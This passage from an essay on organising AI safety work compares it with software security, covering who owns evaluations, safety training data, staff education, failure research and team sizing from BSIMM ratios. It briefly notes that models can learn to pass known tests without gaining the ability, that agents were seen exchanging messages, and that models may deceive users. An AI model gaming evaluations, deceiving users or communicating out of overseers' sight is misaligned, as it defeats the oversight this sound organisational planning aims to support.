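Code scanning at GitHub is the closest precedent, and AI developers can divide up automated evaluations the same way. A model team will want results several times during training, and waiting for a central group to start each run would slow the team down for no benefit.

Central ownership matters more for AI tests than it did for scanners. A developer who reads a scanner's rule and changes her code to satisfy it has usually removed the flaw, but a model trained until it passes a known test may have learned to pass that test and little else. The central group should therefore keep some tests secret from the model teams and use them only for the results that count towards release. Model teams can run the rest as often as they like.

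The prediction about ownership could fail because useful tests depend on what a new model can do, and the model team learns this first. If a central group takes two months to write a test for a new ability, the model team may have written its own by then, and executives may be using those results. Giving the central group access to unfinished models would help prevent this.

### Safety training data and staff education

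Safety training data consists largely of example requests and the responses a model should learn to give. The closest software equivalent to writing this data is writing secure code, which product teams always did. The model team also knows what else is in the training data and can see when a new batch of examples makes the model refuse harmless requests.

Pope's argument supports this prediction. If no adversary adapts during training, a model team can improve the data by trial and error, and its results should last. Williams-King and colleagues, however, argue that safety training always leaves gaps. If so, central specialists may have to replace piecemeal examples with a general method, as Google's engineers did with SQL injection.

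Language models have no equivalent of Google's database library yet, so a central group that hands over the training data loses some control over the result. Executives may decide that this risk is too great, which is why confidence in this prediction is only 60%.

Staff education is easier to hand over, and Black Duck has found that mature software firms are already moving it into developers' tools. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company could get a warning when she gives a test agent internet access, while she can still change the setting.

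But a warning in a tool covers only problems that someone has foreseen. The OpenAI staff who saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026 needed to recognise a new kind of incident. *Security Mindset* describes a more promising way to prepare teams for this. Its author found it hard to teach most engineers to think like attackers, but one or two security champions in a team made a large difference. Development teams also had to list at least three ways to abuse each feature they planned. Model teams could do the same before each experiment, with a local safety contact to check the answers. A central group would still have to train those contacts, so some central teaching is likely to survive.

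### Research on new failures

This is the least certain prediction. The original reason for it was that few software companies pay for open-ended research. Black Duck (2025) reports that the number with a research group grew by 30% in BSIMM15. The scorecard doesn't give the size of those firms, so it is plausible but unproven that only the largest can afford such a group.

AI developers have more reason to pay for this research than most software companies. The software industry saw many examples of each common flaw before it worked out the right fix, and *Security Mindset* argues that AI developers may not get as many chances. They also can't buy a scanner for kinds of failure that nobody has described yet.

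The research can also help the model team, since a method that stops a model from deceiving its users makes a better product. This is the most important difference from offensive research in software. It gives executives a commercial reason to fund the research, but also a reason to move the researchers into the teams that train models, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. Such a move would count as a closure in the table unless a separate group remained. Researchers inside a model team may do excellent work, but their manager can move them to other work before a launch.

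Smaller developers can rely on published research and on outside groups such as METR, and many probably will. If an AI system could do good safety research cheaply, a developer with 50 employees could afford its own research programme, though it would still need someone to read the results.

### How many people?

Managers often ask for a ratio. Across all the firms in BSIMM14, Black Duck found a median of 1.38 central security specialists per 100 developers. At the 66 firms with 700 or more developers, the median was 0.69. For an AI developer with 2,000 technical staff, the arithmetic is:

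- all firms: 2,000 × 1.38 ÷ 100 = 27.6, or about 28 people;
- larger firms: 2,000 × 0.69 ÷ 100 = 13.8, or about 14 people.

The second figure is the better match for a company of this size. But averages give quite different answers, because a few firms have very large groups for their size. The average ratio was 1.61 at the larger firms, which implies 32 people, and 3.87 across all firms, which implies 77. A manager could therefore use the same table to justify anything from 14 to 77 people. The central ratio also excludes security champions, and the larger firms had a median of two of these per 100 developers, or 40 for this company.

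These figures are poor targets because they describe what firms had, and BSIMM doesn't show whether it was enough to prevent breaches. The amount of work also depends on different things in software security and AI safety. The median firm in BSIMM14 had 121 applications, and the BSIMM16 totals in Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec* give an average of about 820 per firm. A security group of 14 can give most of those applications only a scan and a questionnaire. An AI developer may have only five important models, but each needs weeks of expert testing, and the work grows with what the model can do, even if the number of employees stays the same.

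The ratios also cover different jobs. Software security groups usually exclude the people who defend the company's network, and most have no research group. An AI developer's "safety team" may include researchers, policy staff and people who write training data, so a company that reports 100 safety staff could have a smaller central group than one that reports 30.

It makes more sense to size the team from the work it has to do. If the company wants someone on call for incidents at all times, and each person takes one week in six, it needs six people. Assume five more for policy, release criteria and the exceptions record, ten to build and maintain evaluations, and twelve, plus outside specialists, for adversarial testing. The total is 33 employees before any research. With only 14, the company could fill the incident rota and the policy jobs, but would have just three people left for evaluations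 and adversarial testing.

Those numbers are assumptions, and a company that already has a security team on call could share that team's rota. The calculation is still more useful than a ratio, because an executive who wants to cut the total has to say which work will stop or who else will do it.
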